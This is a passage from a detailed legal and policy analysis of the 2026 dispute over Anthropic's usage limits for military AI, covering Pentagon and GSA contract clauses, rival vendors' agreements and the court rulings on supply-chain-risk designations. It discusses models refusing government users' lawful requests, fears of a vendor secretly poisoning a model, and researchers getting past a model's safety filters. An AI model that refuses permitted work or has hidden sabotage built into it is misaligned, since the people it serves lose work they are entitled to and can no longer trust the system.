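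The clause's effect also depends heavily on what "lawful" means. The most detailed American rules on autonomous weapons are in Pentagon Directive 3000.09. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that senior officials review certain weapons before the military develops or fields them. It does not require a person to approve every strike, and the Pentagon can amend it. A vendor that agrees to any lawful use therefore agrees to whatever later versions of the directive allow, unless the contract specifies the current one.

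Hegseth also wrote that the department must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses to user prompts". He gave the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office 90 days to establish benchmarks for objectivity and make them a primary criterion for purchases. This part of the memorandum does concern how a model is trained to behave. Its wording covers only training that makes a model's answers less truthful, and a model that declines to choose a target has not given a false answer. But officials have considerable discretion over benchmarks, and could give a model a poor score for refusing too often.

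Other instructions in the memorandum could affect restrictions less directly. Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, which would leave a vendor little time to adapt and test a separate military version. He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Amodei thought the opposite about autonomous weapons, so the two men disagreed about how much risk was acceptable as well as who should decide.

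The memorandum also requires program managers to buy AI systems whose parts another company can replace without the main contractor's help. This could considerably strengthen the Pentagon's bargaining position, because a vendor has less power to insist on its terms if the Pentagon can quickly replace its model. It would also make a DPA order harder to justify, since the Pentagon would struggle to argue that it needed one particular model.

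### The order on "woke AI"

President Trump's Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025), covers how a model answers rather than what customers may use it for. It requires agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". First, a model must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and must acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Second, it must be a neutral, nonpartisan tool, and developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

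The order applies most directly to behavior trained into the model and to any hidden instructions the vendor gives it. It does not prohibit usage policies. Trump called Anthropic "woke" in his February 27 post, but an official who wanted to use the order against Claude's limits would have to explain why refusing to help with surveillance is a partisan judgment, which would be hard if the refusal applies whichever party is in power. Trump also directed the Office of Management and Budget, the White House agency that oversees federal management, to make exceptions where appropriate for national security systems, so the order may not apply to the Pentagon's most sensitive uses.

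The budget office issued its guidance, memorandum M-26-04, in December 2025. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) summarizes it as requiring transparency, documentation and disclosure, and directing agencies to revise their purchasing policies. This is much milder than requiring a vendor to retrain its model. The order lets a vendor meet part of the neutrality principle by disclosing material such as the model's instructions and test results.

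The budget office's guidance also lists the vendor's acceptable use policy among the basic documents that agencies should obtain. Within a month of that guidance, Hegseth took the position that the Pentagon should refuse to accept such policies. The two positions do not strictly conflict, since an agency can read a policy and then negotiate its removal, but they show that the administration had no single view of what usage policies were for.

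The order was still in force in the fall of 2026, but by then GSA had removed most of the order's language from the contract clause meant to carry it out.

### GSA's clause and its retreat

According to the district court, GSA and Anthropic announced an agreement in August 2025 to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. On March 6, 2026, a week after Trump told agencies to stop using Claude, GSA proposed a standard clause for AI contracts that went further than Hegseth's memorandum.

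GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. It would also have barred the system from refusing to produce outputs or conduct analyses because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or the developer. GSA added that this did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights.

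The license would have overridden usage policies, much like the Pentagon's clause. The ban on refusals would also have affected real-time safeguards, because a filter that blocks a lawful request is usually enforcing the vendor's policy. The draft was less clear about refusals that come from training, because they also reflect the vendor's policies, but the draft would not have required the vendor to remove them.

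This could have given companies that wanted to keep their restrictions a reason to train them into the model's weights, where they are hardest for anyone to adjust for a legitimate government user. A vendor that relied on filters would have had to switch some of them off, but a vendor that had trained the same limits into its model could have kept them.

The draft was also meant to prevail over the rest of the contract. GSA treated it as part of the description of what the government was buying, and that description takes precedence when the terms of a standard commercial contract conflict. According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), the clause would have overridden even license terms that the government had already accepted. The main contractor would have been responsible for the developer's compliance, so a company reselling Claude would have needed Anthropic's cooperation.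 However, the draft would still have allowed an agency and a contractor to agree to revise the license for a particular order.

Companies and advocacy groups objected. *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation, expressed "grave concerns" and singled out the irrevocable license.

GSA published a much narrower draft on June 17. Under this draft, the government could use a model only for the purposes and work described in the contract or order, and only with the features the vendor sold commercially. The vendor would not have to disclose its weights, source code or trade secrets. The draft also dropped the ban on refusals (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*).

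GSA issued the final version as a class deviation at the end of September. It took effect on October 19, although contracting officers could use it earlier. GSA still plans a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) lists many changes from the June draft, but not a return to the March license.

Some parts of the final clause still affect model restrictions. The contractor must use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" the model so that it answers factual questions accurately and objectively. The government may test the model for bias, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend its use at any time. If a change to the model significantly weakens its safety guardrails or behavioral constraints, the contractor must report it within seven days, which implies that the government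 relies on the vendor's restrictions.

*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes the final clause as also overriding conflicting vendor policies and terms of service. The override matters only when two terms conflict, so it is narrower than the March draft, though it sounds as broad. A usage policy that bans autonomous weapons does not conflict with a duty to answer factual questions accurately, but it could conflict with an order that describes weapons work as the purpose of the purchase. In that case, the vendor would know what the agency wanted before accepting the order.

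Commentators were mostly relieved by the final clause. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, who thought the changes reflected how unworkable the "unbiased AI" requirement was, technically and contractually. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation worried that officials could label any content they disliked "ideological". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the clause still gave an official "a little bit of room" to coerce a vendor, though much less than the earlier drafts had.

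GSA's retreat shows that a buyer's power depends on whether sellers will accept its terms. The Pentagon was negotiating mainly with a few AI developers, and when Anthropic refused, it could turn to others. GSA's clause would have affected a much larger group of software companies and resellers. Many of them objected, and the government could hardly replace them all. Palantir, which supplied Claude to the Pentagon, called for GSA to withdraw the rule entirely.

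### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Anthropic's competitors were more willing to accept the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein noted that by February 25, 2026, other leading AI companies had reportedly agreed to them for unclassified work, and xAI had agreed to them for classified work as well. But the phrase "all lawful uses" doesn't show how the companies' agreements differ.

xAI appears to have kept the least. Press reports in February described the company as accepting the Pentagon's standard and did not mention any limits of its own.

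The day after Hegseth's deadline, OpenAI published parts of its agreement in *Our agreement with the Department of War*. Under the agreement, the Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The original surveillance terms mainly required the Pentagon to follow existing law, including the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches.

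Such a limit adds little to the law when the parties sign, but it could matter if the law changes. OpenAI argued that the contract refers to the rules as they existed when it was signed, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limits by amending its own policy. The published text partly supports this, because it cites the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. But the sentence about human control has no date, and the Pentagon could argue that it refers to whatever policy is in force when the military uses the model.

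After criticism, OpenAI announced stronger language on surveillance in early March. The new text prohibits the intentional use of OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data that the government buys. This addresses much of Amodei's concern about purchased records, at least on paper. But because the text prohibits only intentional use, it could still allow a program that targets foreigners and incidentally collects information about Americans.

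OpenAI relied more on how it would deliver the models. It said it would run them only in the cloud, keep control of its own safeguards, and involve staff with security clearances. Cloud delivery makes it harder to put a model inside a drone that may lose its connection, and a company that runs the safeguards can block a request even if the contract permits it. Anthropic had none of this control over Claude Gov.

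Hegseth objected to a vendor veto, but OpenAI's arrangement seems closer to one than Anthropic's was, because a filter can stop a request immediately, while a contract term can only support a complaint afterward. The Pentagon may have cared more about the principle than about practical control. It may also have expected OpenAI's safeguards to cause little trouble, or just wanted another supplier quickly.

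Google's terms are less certain because they come from press reports. The Information reported in April 2026 that Google had agreed to classified use of its models for any lawful government purpose. According to that report, the contract states that the system is not intended, and should not be used, for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It also states that Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and requires the company to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

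If the report is accurate, Google kept wording on both subjects that mattered to Anthropic but gave up most of the means to enforce it. "Should not be used" is weaker than "may not be used", and the statement about vetoes suggests that the Pentagon would ultimately decide what counts as appropriate oversight. Google's duty to adjust its filters is the opposite of OpenAI's position and resembles what GSA proposed in March and later dropped. The Pentagon thus apparently got by agreement something close to the removal of real-time safeguards, the third of the five demands it might have made under the DPA.

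These agreements weaken Anthropic's bargaining position, but they are not evidence that the government could have imposed the same terms on an unwilling company. They also show that vendors had options besides accepting or refusing "all lawful uses". A vendor might keep a limit by running the model itself, locking today's rules into the contract, or describing the permitted work narrowly.

### Who should set the limits

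The Pentagon's supporters argue that voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defense secretary, but the public has no similar way to hold the head of an AI company accountable. Thayer (2026) made this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. Thayer wrote that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but it cannot expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

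Thayer also argued that a vendor's power to withhold, alter or put conditions on an important technology creates a risk even if the vendor does not intend sabotage. This is a reasonable worry about a service that a company can shut off or change remotely. It applies less well to Claude Gov, because Anthropic could not access the Pentagon's copies. The usage policy was a condition, but the Pentagon had known about it since it began using the model.

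The argument is more convincing about dependence. Military needs can change during a contract, and a limit that seemed harmless in peacetime might stop officers from doing something urgent in a war. By then the military may have built its plans and software around the model, and replacing it could take months. A sensible buyer would try to refuse the limit or arrange for a second supplier before it comes to depend on the model.

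But Thayer's argument supports the government's power as a buyer, not compulsion under the DPA. If a company may decline the government's business, the Pentagon's remedy for terms it dislikes is to buy from someone else. Anyone who favors compulsion needs a further argument, for example that no other supplier could meet an urgent need.

Anthropic's supporters can accept most of the point about accountability. Amodei wrote in February that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. In a January 15 email to the Pentagon, quoted by the district court, he wrote that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". On this view, a developer that sets such limits is like any careful manufacturer that refuses to sell a product for a job the product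 cannot do safely.

The Pentagon can fairly reply that a buyer can test a product and accept the risk. Armies use equipment in ways its makers never intended, and officers may know more than an AI company about which errors matter in combat. Whether this answers Amodei depends on who knows more about how the model fails and who is harmed when it does. Rare mistakes in a language model are hard to test for, so the developer may well know things about its failures that the customer doesn't. The people most at risk from an autonomous weapon's mistakes may be civilians, who have not accepted that risk. A vendor that could be sued over their deaths also has its own interest in how the customer uses the model.

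The safety argument applies much better to autonomous weapons than to surveillance. Amodei's main objection to surveillance was that the law allows too much of it, and a more reliable model would not have resolved that objection. A company is entitled to make political judgments like this about its own sales, as many do when they refuse to supply certain industries, but it can't claim special expertise in how much surveillance a democracy should permit.

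### Leaving the rules to Congress

Rozenshtein thinks neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic should decide. He argued in February 2026 that the dispute arose because Congress had set no substantive rules for military AI. If Congress had legislated on autonomous weapons and surveillance, he wrote, Anthropic would probably have been far more comfortable selling to the military, and Hegseth would have had no reason to threaten the company.

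A statute would also work well with the Pentagon's clause permitting any lawful use. If Congress banned a use, the ban would apply under every contract with that clause. Vendors would not have to negotiate for the ban, and none could win business by offering to drop it. Unlike Directive 3000.09, a statute would bind the defense secretary until Congress changed it.

Rozenshtein may be too optimistic about how much of the dispute this would have resolved. Congress might have authorized the surveillance that Anthropic opposed, and the company would then have faced the same demand with a weaker public case. A statute is also a clumsy way to deal with reliability. A model that is too error-prone to control a weapon this year might be reliable enough next year, and Congress cannot easily revise the law that quickly. Legislators could instead require a certain level of testing before the military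 uses a model for a given purpose, but someone would still have to judge whether the model had passed.

Before the dispute, Congress had mostly asked the Pentagon for information. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the armed services committees when it changes Directive 3000.09, and the act for fiscal 2025 requires regular reports on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. The Pentagon can still loosen its policy under these laws, but it is harder to do so unnoticed.

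In March 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, proposed the AI Guardrails Act, which would restrict the Pentagon's use of AI to kill people without human authorization, conduct mass surveillance of Americans, and launch nuclear weapons. The first two restrictions resemble the limits that Anthropic had refused to give up. H.R. 7688, the House bill to renew the DPA, mainly addresses when the president may compel a supplier rather than what the military may do with the product.

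The natural place for rules like Slotkin's is the defense authorization act, which Congress passes almost every year. The fiscal 2027 act is the first Congress has had to write since Hegseth's ultimatum. A short provision in it could do more than a usage policy to restrict military AI, because it would cover every vendor's models and any the Pentagon builds itself.

Its effect would depend heavily on the definitions. A ban on killing "without human authorization" could mean that a person must approve each target, or only that a commander must approve the mission before the weapon selects its own targets. "Mass surveillance" might or might not include buying Americans' location records from a data broker and having a model search them. If Congress left those terms vague, the Pentagon's lawyers would initially decide what they meant, and an any-lawful-use clause would give the vendor no say.

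## Excluding a vendor that keeps its restrictions

If a vendor will not accept the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon can buy from someone else, end its existing contracts with the vendor, or designate it a supply chain risk. In March 2026 the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The designation did not require Anthropic to change Claude, so the government did not need the DPA. But a company that could lose its military business, including sales through other contractors, has a strong reason to reconsider its restrictions.

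### Buying elsewhere, ending a contract and designating a risk

Buying from a competitor harms the vendor least. The vendor loses a sale but can compete for the next one, and the Pentagon makes no finding against it.

Ending a contract is more disruptive, though it mainly affects the two parties. The government can normally do this for its own convenience if it pays for the work already done. But in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing government work in retaliation for their speech. Courts weigh the contractor's right to speak against the government's interests as a customer. In Anthropic's case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president. She wrote in her ruling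 that the government's lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no.

A designation also affects companies that have no dispute with the Pentagon. A contractor that has built Claude into a military product has to remove it, whatever the contractor thinks of Anthropic's limits. Every other customer also learns that the government considers Anthropic a danger.

Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, pointed out that the Pentagon could have ended its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary purchasing channels. The government argued that this would not have addressed Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. That concern is reasonable, since the Pentagon received Claude mostly through partners such as Palantir, but Judge Lin found no mention of it in the memorandum that justified the designation. She also noted that ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts with companies that have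 been suspended or debarred, the government's usual way of excluding contractors it considers irresponsible.

### What section 3252 and section 4713 require

On March 3, the Pentagon designated Anthropic under two statutes, section 3252 and section 4713. Congress passed section 3252 in 2010 because it worried that a global technology industry left military systems open to attack. Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and other agencies can use it too.

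| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| What the exclusion can cover | The Pentagon's national security systems and certain technology bought for them | The agency's contracts, and subcontracts for work on its behalf |
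| Advance notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it | Required, unless an urgent security interest justifies a delay |
| Where the supplier can sue | Anthropic sued in a federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |

Both statutes require a written finding that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Under section 3252, the defense secretary must also tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. The Pentagon's regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

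Neither statute lets the Pentagon bar its contractors from all business with a designated company. An aircraft manufacturer could still use Claude to design a civilian airliner, even if it could not use Claude on a fighter for the Pentagon. Hegseth's February 27 ban covered all business with Anthropic, and the government later conceded in court that no statute supported it.

Section 3252 also limits lawsuits. If the government restricts disclosure of its finding, federal courts cannot review actions "under such authority." Lawfare argued that this limit might protect only the decision to keep information secret, not the designation itself, and that Anthropic had other ways around it. The limit did not keep Anthropic out of court, and the government eventually filed its whole administrative record publicly.

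### Judge Lin's ruling on the section 3252 designation

On August 27, Judge Lin ruled on three connected actions: Trump's order that agencies stop using Claude, Hegseth's post, and the formal designation under section 3252. The government's explanation for all three came from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Anthropic.

Michael argued that Anthropic's contract terms amounted to an "operational veto" and that this alone met the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. Lin disagreed because she read the definition as covering hidden acts such as sabotage or malicious code, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She reasoned that if stubbornness about contract terms made a supplier a potential adversary, the statute would barely restrict the secretary.

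In court, the government relied more on its fear that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version of Claude. The Pentagon no longer trusted the company because it had criticized the Pentagon and questioned how the military used Claude. A strong moral objection could give someone a motive for sabotage, but Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to interfere or planned to. The Pentagon also tests each new model and decides whether to install it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Lin concluded that Anthropic stood out only because it had asked questions and publicly explained its refusal.

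She also found procedural failures. Hegseth declared that milder measures were unavailable, but nothing showed that anyone had considered them, and he did not discuss any in his letters to Congress. Michael wrote the risk assessment, even though the Pentagon's regulations assigned it to the under secretary for intelligence. He finished it one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation.

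The government's explanation then changed. On March 17, Michael told the court that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not do this to a model the Pentagon had already installed. A week later, Michael wrote only about the danger of future updates. Lin took the changing explanation, the haste, and the missing procedures as signs that the official reasons were not the real ones.

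#### Retaliation for speech

Lin had strong direct evidence on the First Amendment claim. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael had cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason its risk level had risen. The government answered that it would have made the same assessment even if Anthropic had refused quietly.

Lin rejected this for several reasons. The two limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon praised Claude and gave Anthropic a high security clearance. The private negotiations stayed polite, and the record contained no mention of a supply chain risk until the dispute had reached the press. Trump and Hegseth acted the day after Amodei's public refusal.

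She also relied on the government's claim that Anthropic might secretly change Claude whatever the contract allowed, which in her view meant that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have protected the company. This point seems weaker, because on February 24 Hegseth had explicitly made the designation depend on whether Anthropic accepted those terms. His ultimatum is good evidence that the refusal itself mattered a great deal. But the government had to show that it would have taken the same actions without the public criticism, and its own documents made that difficult.

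#### Due process

The Fifth Amendment requires fair procedures before the government takes away certain interests. Harm to reputation alone usually doesn't trigger this requirement, but Anthropic had also lost the right to be considered for government work. Lin held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond first, because it had shown no urgent reason to skip these steps.

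A response from Anthropic could have made a difference. Michael's main fear was that the company would disable Claude during an operation, and it could have explained why it had no way to do that.

Lin set aside the designation and Hegseth's ban on dealings with Anthropic, and ruled that the company should get a permanent injunction. She refused to delay the injunction by a week. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the government free to end its contracts with the company lawfully.

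### Calling a vendor both essential and a risk

Amodei had called Hegseth's two threats contradictory. Lin counted the DPA threat as evidence that the government lacked a genuine security reason for its actions because, in her view, the threat implied that Anthropic was essential rather than dangerous. She gave similar weight to an email Michael sent on March 4, the day after the designation, telling Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. Government officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, in several sensitive areas.

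The two threats can be consistent, though. Suppose an army depends on one factory for a critical part, and the owner says he won't supply it for certain wars. The government might reasonably consider forcing him to supply it, or switching to another factory and cutting him out. Both would be ways to stop depending on his consent. Hegseth's threats make sense together if he was worried that Anthropic might refuse to support a lawful operation.

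A government that feared a company might secretly damage its software would hardly want to force that company to keep supplying it. Since Lin read section 3252 as a law about sabotage, the DPA threat was good evidence against the designation. The threat would be weaker evidence under a statute that also covered unreliable suppliers.

The designation could also make a later DPA order harder to defend in court. Anthropic would cite Hegseth's finding that its products put national security at risk. A court would probably still let the president decide whether the military needed Claude. But a judge deciding whether to suspend the order might ask why the Pentagon urgently needed a product it had recently banned.

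### The appeals court's ruling on the section 4713 designation

The challenge to the section 4713 designation went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On April 8 the court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The judges compared "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the risk of interfering in how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. The designation therefore stayed in force while Lin's orders blocked the other designation.

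At the argument in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao focused on how unpredictable AI models are. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas saying Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Lin later drew nearly the opposite conclusion from this unpredictability, reasoning that a problem all AI models share cannot explain why the Pentagon excluded only one company.

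On September 25 the court upheld the designation, two votes to one. Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk that the statute covers. He relied on these facts:

- Anthropic acknowledges that it builds restrictions into Claude to stop the model from doing things the company wants to prevent.
- On more than one occasion, those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what a government user asked.
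- There had recently been a dispute about whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation that was already under way.

In his view, these together left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended". An officer who has planned an operation around a model needs to know that it will work, and a refusal can do as much harm as a malfunction, even if the vendor meant well.

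The facts are less clear than this summary suggests. The government's best-known example of a refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, did not involve Claude Gov. Lin found that the concern about the overseas operation came from an unnamed Anthropic executive's comment to a software supplier. Amodei had confirmed that Anthropic did not object to that use before the Pentagon designated the company.

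Still, the Pentagon could reasonably worry about both. Contractors might build the commercial version into products for the military, and Amodei's reassurance about one operation did not cover the next. Courts usually give officials considerable room to make such predictions. The facts seem to justify buying from another vendor. Whether they also show a "supply chain risk" depends on how broadly a court reads the statute.

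#### How open restrictions can fit the definition

Section 4713 is easier to apply to Anthropic than section 3252, because the government does not have to call the company an adversary. Its definition also covers a risk that someone may "manipulate" a product's design to "deny" or "disrupt" its use. Read broadly, those words could describe a developer that trains its model to refuse certain tasks.

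But they could also describe many ordinary products. Color copiers often block the copying of banknotes, but few people would call this a supply chain attack. The words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", suggest that Congress was thinking of tampering rather than features the seller discloses to customers. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling and argues that the record of Congress's deliberations points to a different kind of threat.

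Congress must have meant to cover more people when it replaced the older law's "an adversary" with "any person" in 2018, and a defender of the ruling could answer by citing this broader wording. But the change bears more on who can create a risk than on what they must do to create one. For example, "any person" would cover an honest vendor's employee who commits sabotage, without turning every disclosed restriction into a risk.

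#### The constitutional claims and the dissent

Katsas also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. He found the procedure fair because the Pentagon promptly told the company about its exclusion and the reasons for it, then gave it a chance to contest the decision. According to Anthropic's brief to the appeals court (2026), the company received notice on March 4 but did not receive the formal determination until March 19.

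On speech, Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term it considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI. The two courts were partly considering different speech. Lin emphasized Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon's demand, which was much closer to the dispute than its campaign for regulation. An official who doesn't care about a company's views on AI laws might still want to punish it for embarrassing him in the press.

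Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The Clearinghouse describes her as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. That can hardly be right, since it would support the majority, and the summary presumably omits a "not". Her skepticism was already clear in May, when she described the Pentagon's actions as "spectacular overreach", as Whitford (2026) reports in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*.

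### What the two rulings allow now

Both rulings can stand because they apply to different government actions, and neither court has to follow the other. Lin had no power to set aside the section 4713 designation, since Congress sent challenges under that law to the D.C. Circuit alone. The D.C. Circuit was not reviewing section 3252, Trump's order to other agencies, or Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic.

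For now, the Pentagon may refuse to buy from Anthropic and may keep its contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work, but it may not rely on the section 3252 designation or punish contractors for using Claude elsewhere. Nearly all the civilian agencies that Anthropic sued are barred from carrying out Trump's order, though each may still choose another model for lawful reasons.

The courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile than their results. Hegseth made both findings on the same day, during the same dispute. One court concluded that he was punishing criticism, and the other that he was responding to the vendor's refusal of a contract term. He could have had both motives, but the courts disagreed about which one explained the exclusion, and the different statutes do not account for that disagreement.

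Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case on October 13. The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. If the court grants the request, it would normally set aside the panel's judgment while it reconsiders the case, but that alone would not suspend the designation.

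In California, the government appealed Lin's March preliminary injunction, but both sides asked the appeals court there to wait for the D.C. Circuit. The government would normally have had 60 days to appeal the final judgment as well, but it is unclear whether it did.

### How exclusion can press a vendor to change its model

The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives an agency a way to pressure a vendor to change its model without using the DPA. If restrictions that a vendor openly builds into its model can help justify a designation, the agency can threaten to exclude the vendor unless it removes them. The vendor can refuse, but it then loses the agency's business and any sales to contractors for the agency's work.

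Anthropic estimated that the 2026 measures, if they all stood, would reduce its revenue from defense contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent. It also expected to lose several billion dollars of that year's revenue. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, an agency outside the Pentagon. These figures overstate the effect of section 4713 alone, because they include the much broader measures that Lin blocked. But they suggest that a designation can frighten customers it does not legally cover.

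*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the trade association CCIA, raises a similar concern for the wider technology industry, arguing that the ruling broadens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain where they stand. A software company might reasonably wonder whether a filter it has always disclosed could now count against it.

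Not every safety restriction now justifies exclusion, however. Katsas relied on a combination of built-in restrictions, actual refusals and an unresolved dispute about a military operation. An agency must still find that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are not reasonably available. Other leading models also refuse some requests, and the Pentagon kept buying them. It signed an agreement with OpenAI that left the company in control of its safeguards. This suggests that the Pentagon objected less to restrictions in general than to Anthropic's refusal to accept its terms.

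The government replies that it is declining to depend on a supplier whose product might not do the job, not pressing anyone to redesign anything. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, reads the ruling as confirming that the Pentagon need not rely on a vendor whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Thayer criticized Lin's decision for giving too little weight to the uncertainty such a vendor creates, but agreed with her that courts must still review national security claims.

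This reply is convincing about the Pentagon's own purchases. A buyer does not have to buy a tool with limits it doesn't want, even if its preference leads manufacturers to change their designs, as customers' preferences often do. The Pentagon also has a legitimate interest in what its contractors put into the systems they sell it, which it could not protect just by ending its own contracts with Anthropic.

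But designating a supplier goes further than declining to buy from it, because the government also officially finds that the supplier endangers national security. The reply is also weaker when an official threatens the designation in advance to make a company change its terms, as Hegseth did. A buyer worried only about reliability could have accepted Amodei's offer to help it move to another vendor.

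A vendor that changed its model to avoid exclusion would also be in a weaker legal position than a company under a DPA order. Because it made the change by choice, it could not claim the DPA's protection from liability for complying with an order, and it would find it harder to argue that the government had compelled its speech.

The threat may not produce the model the government wants, either. The Pentagon told Lin that it feared Anthropic might alter a future model without telling anyone. Removing a known restriction would do little to ease that fear, because a vendor cannot easily prove that its next model contains no hidden ones. A vendor that cares enough about its limits can also accept being excluded. Anthropic kept both of its limits when threatened with the designation, so the Pentagon gave up a model it valued without getting the permission it had demanded.

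## What this means for vendors' safety policies and for contracts

A vendor that wants to limit how the government uses its model can write the limit into a contract, enforce it with software around the model, or train it into the weights. None of these protects the limit against every kind of government pressure. Trained-in restrictions are the hardest for the government to remove by order, but since the D.C. Circuit's ruling, an agency can use them to help justify excluding the vendor.

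### How each layer holds up

| | DPA order | Any-lawful-use clause | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The vendor has a slightly better legal argument, but if it loses, the limit disappears at once | Overrides the limit | The vendor keeps the limit and loses the business |
| Real-time safeguards | The vendor has a fair objection if it has never sold the service without them; engineers could remove them quickly | Leaves them in place, unless the contract also covers filters | Can count against the vendor if they block a government user's work |
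| Trained-in restrictions | The vendor has its best objections, and removal is slow and uncertain | Leaves them in place, though frequent refusals might breach a promise about performance | The D.C. Circuit relied on them in upholding the designation |

A usage policy has some value even when the vendor cannot tell whether the customer follows it. Government lawyers can read it before an operation, and an official who ignores it breaks a contract that an inspector general or a congressional committee may later examine.

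How well real-time safeguards hold up depends mostly on who runs them. If the vendor hosts the model, as OpenAI said it would for the Pentagon, the government needs the vendor's engineers to switch off a filter, so it must either get the vendor's agreement or order it to comply. If the government runs its own copy, its technicians may be able to disconnect the filter themselves, leaving the vendor with only a claim for breach of contract.

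Excluding a company only makes its restriction expensive to keep, and some companies can afford that much better than others. Anthropic had a large commercial business to fall back on. A startup that sells only to the military would probably have to drop the restriction or close.

### Whether to move limits into training

A vendor might conclude from Anthropic's experience that it should train its limits into the model. A contract clause could not delete them, and they would still work in a copy the vendor cannot see.

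But training is a poor way to enforce a limit that depends on the customer's purpose. Suppose an analyst asks a model to match a list of names against phone location records. The request looks much the same whether the people are foreign smugglers or American protesters, and the model usually can't check which they are. If the developer trains the model to refuse in both cases, it will block lawful intelligence work that its own usage policy allows. If it trains the model to accept the analyst's explanation, an analyst can get around the limit by lying.

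Trained-in limits are also harder for a government buyer to plan around. A lawyer can read a usage policy and tell a commander in advance what it forbids. Testing can reveal some trained-in refusals, but others may first appear in the middle of an operation.

Filters can cause similar trouble, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026. On June 9 the company released Claude Fable 5, with unusually strong filters against hacking. It gave a few trusted organizations Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's filters. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a license. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

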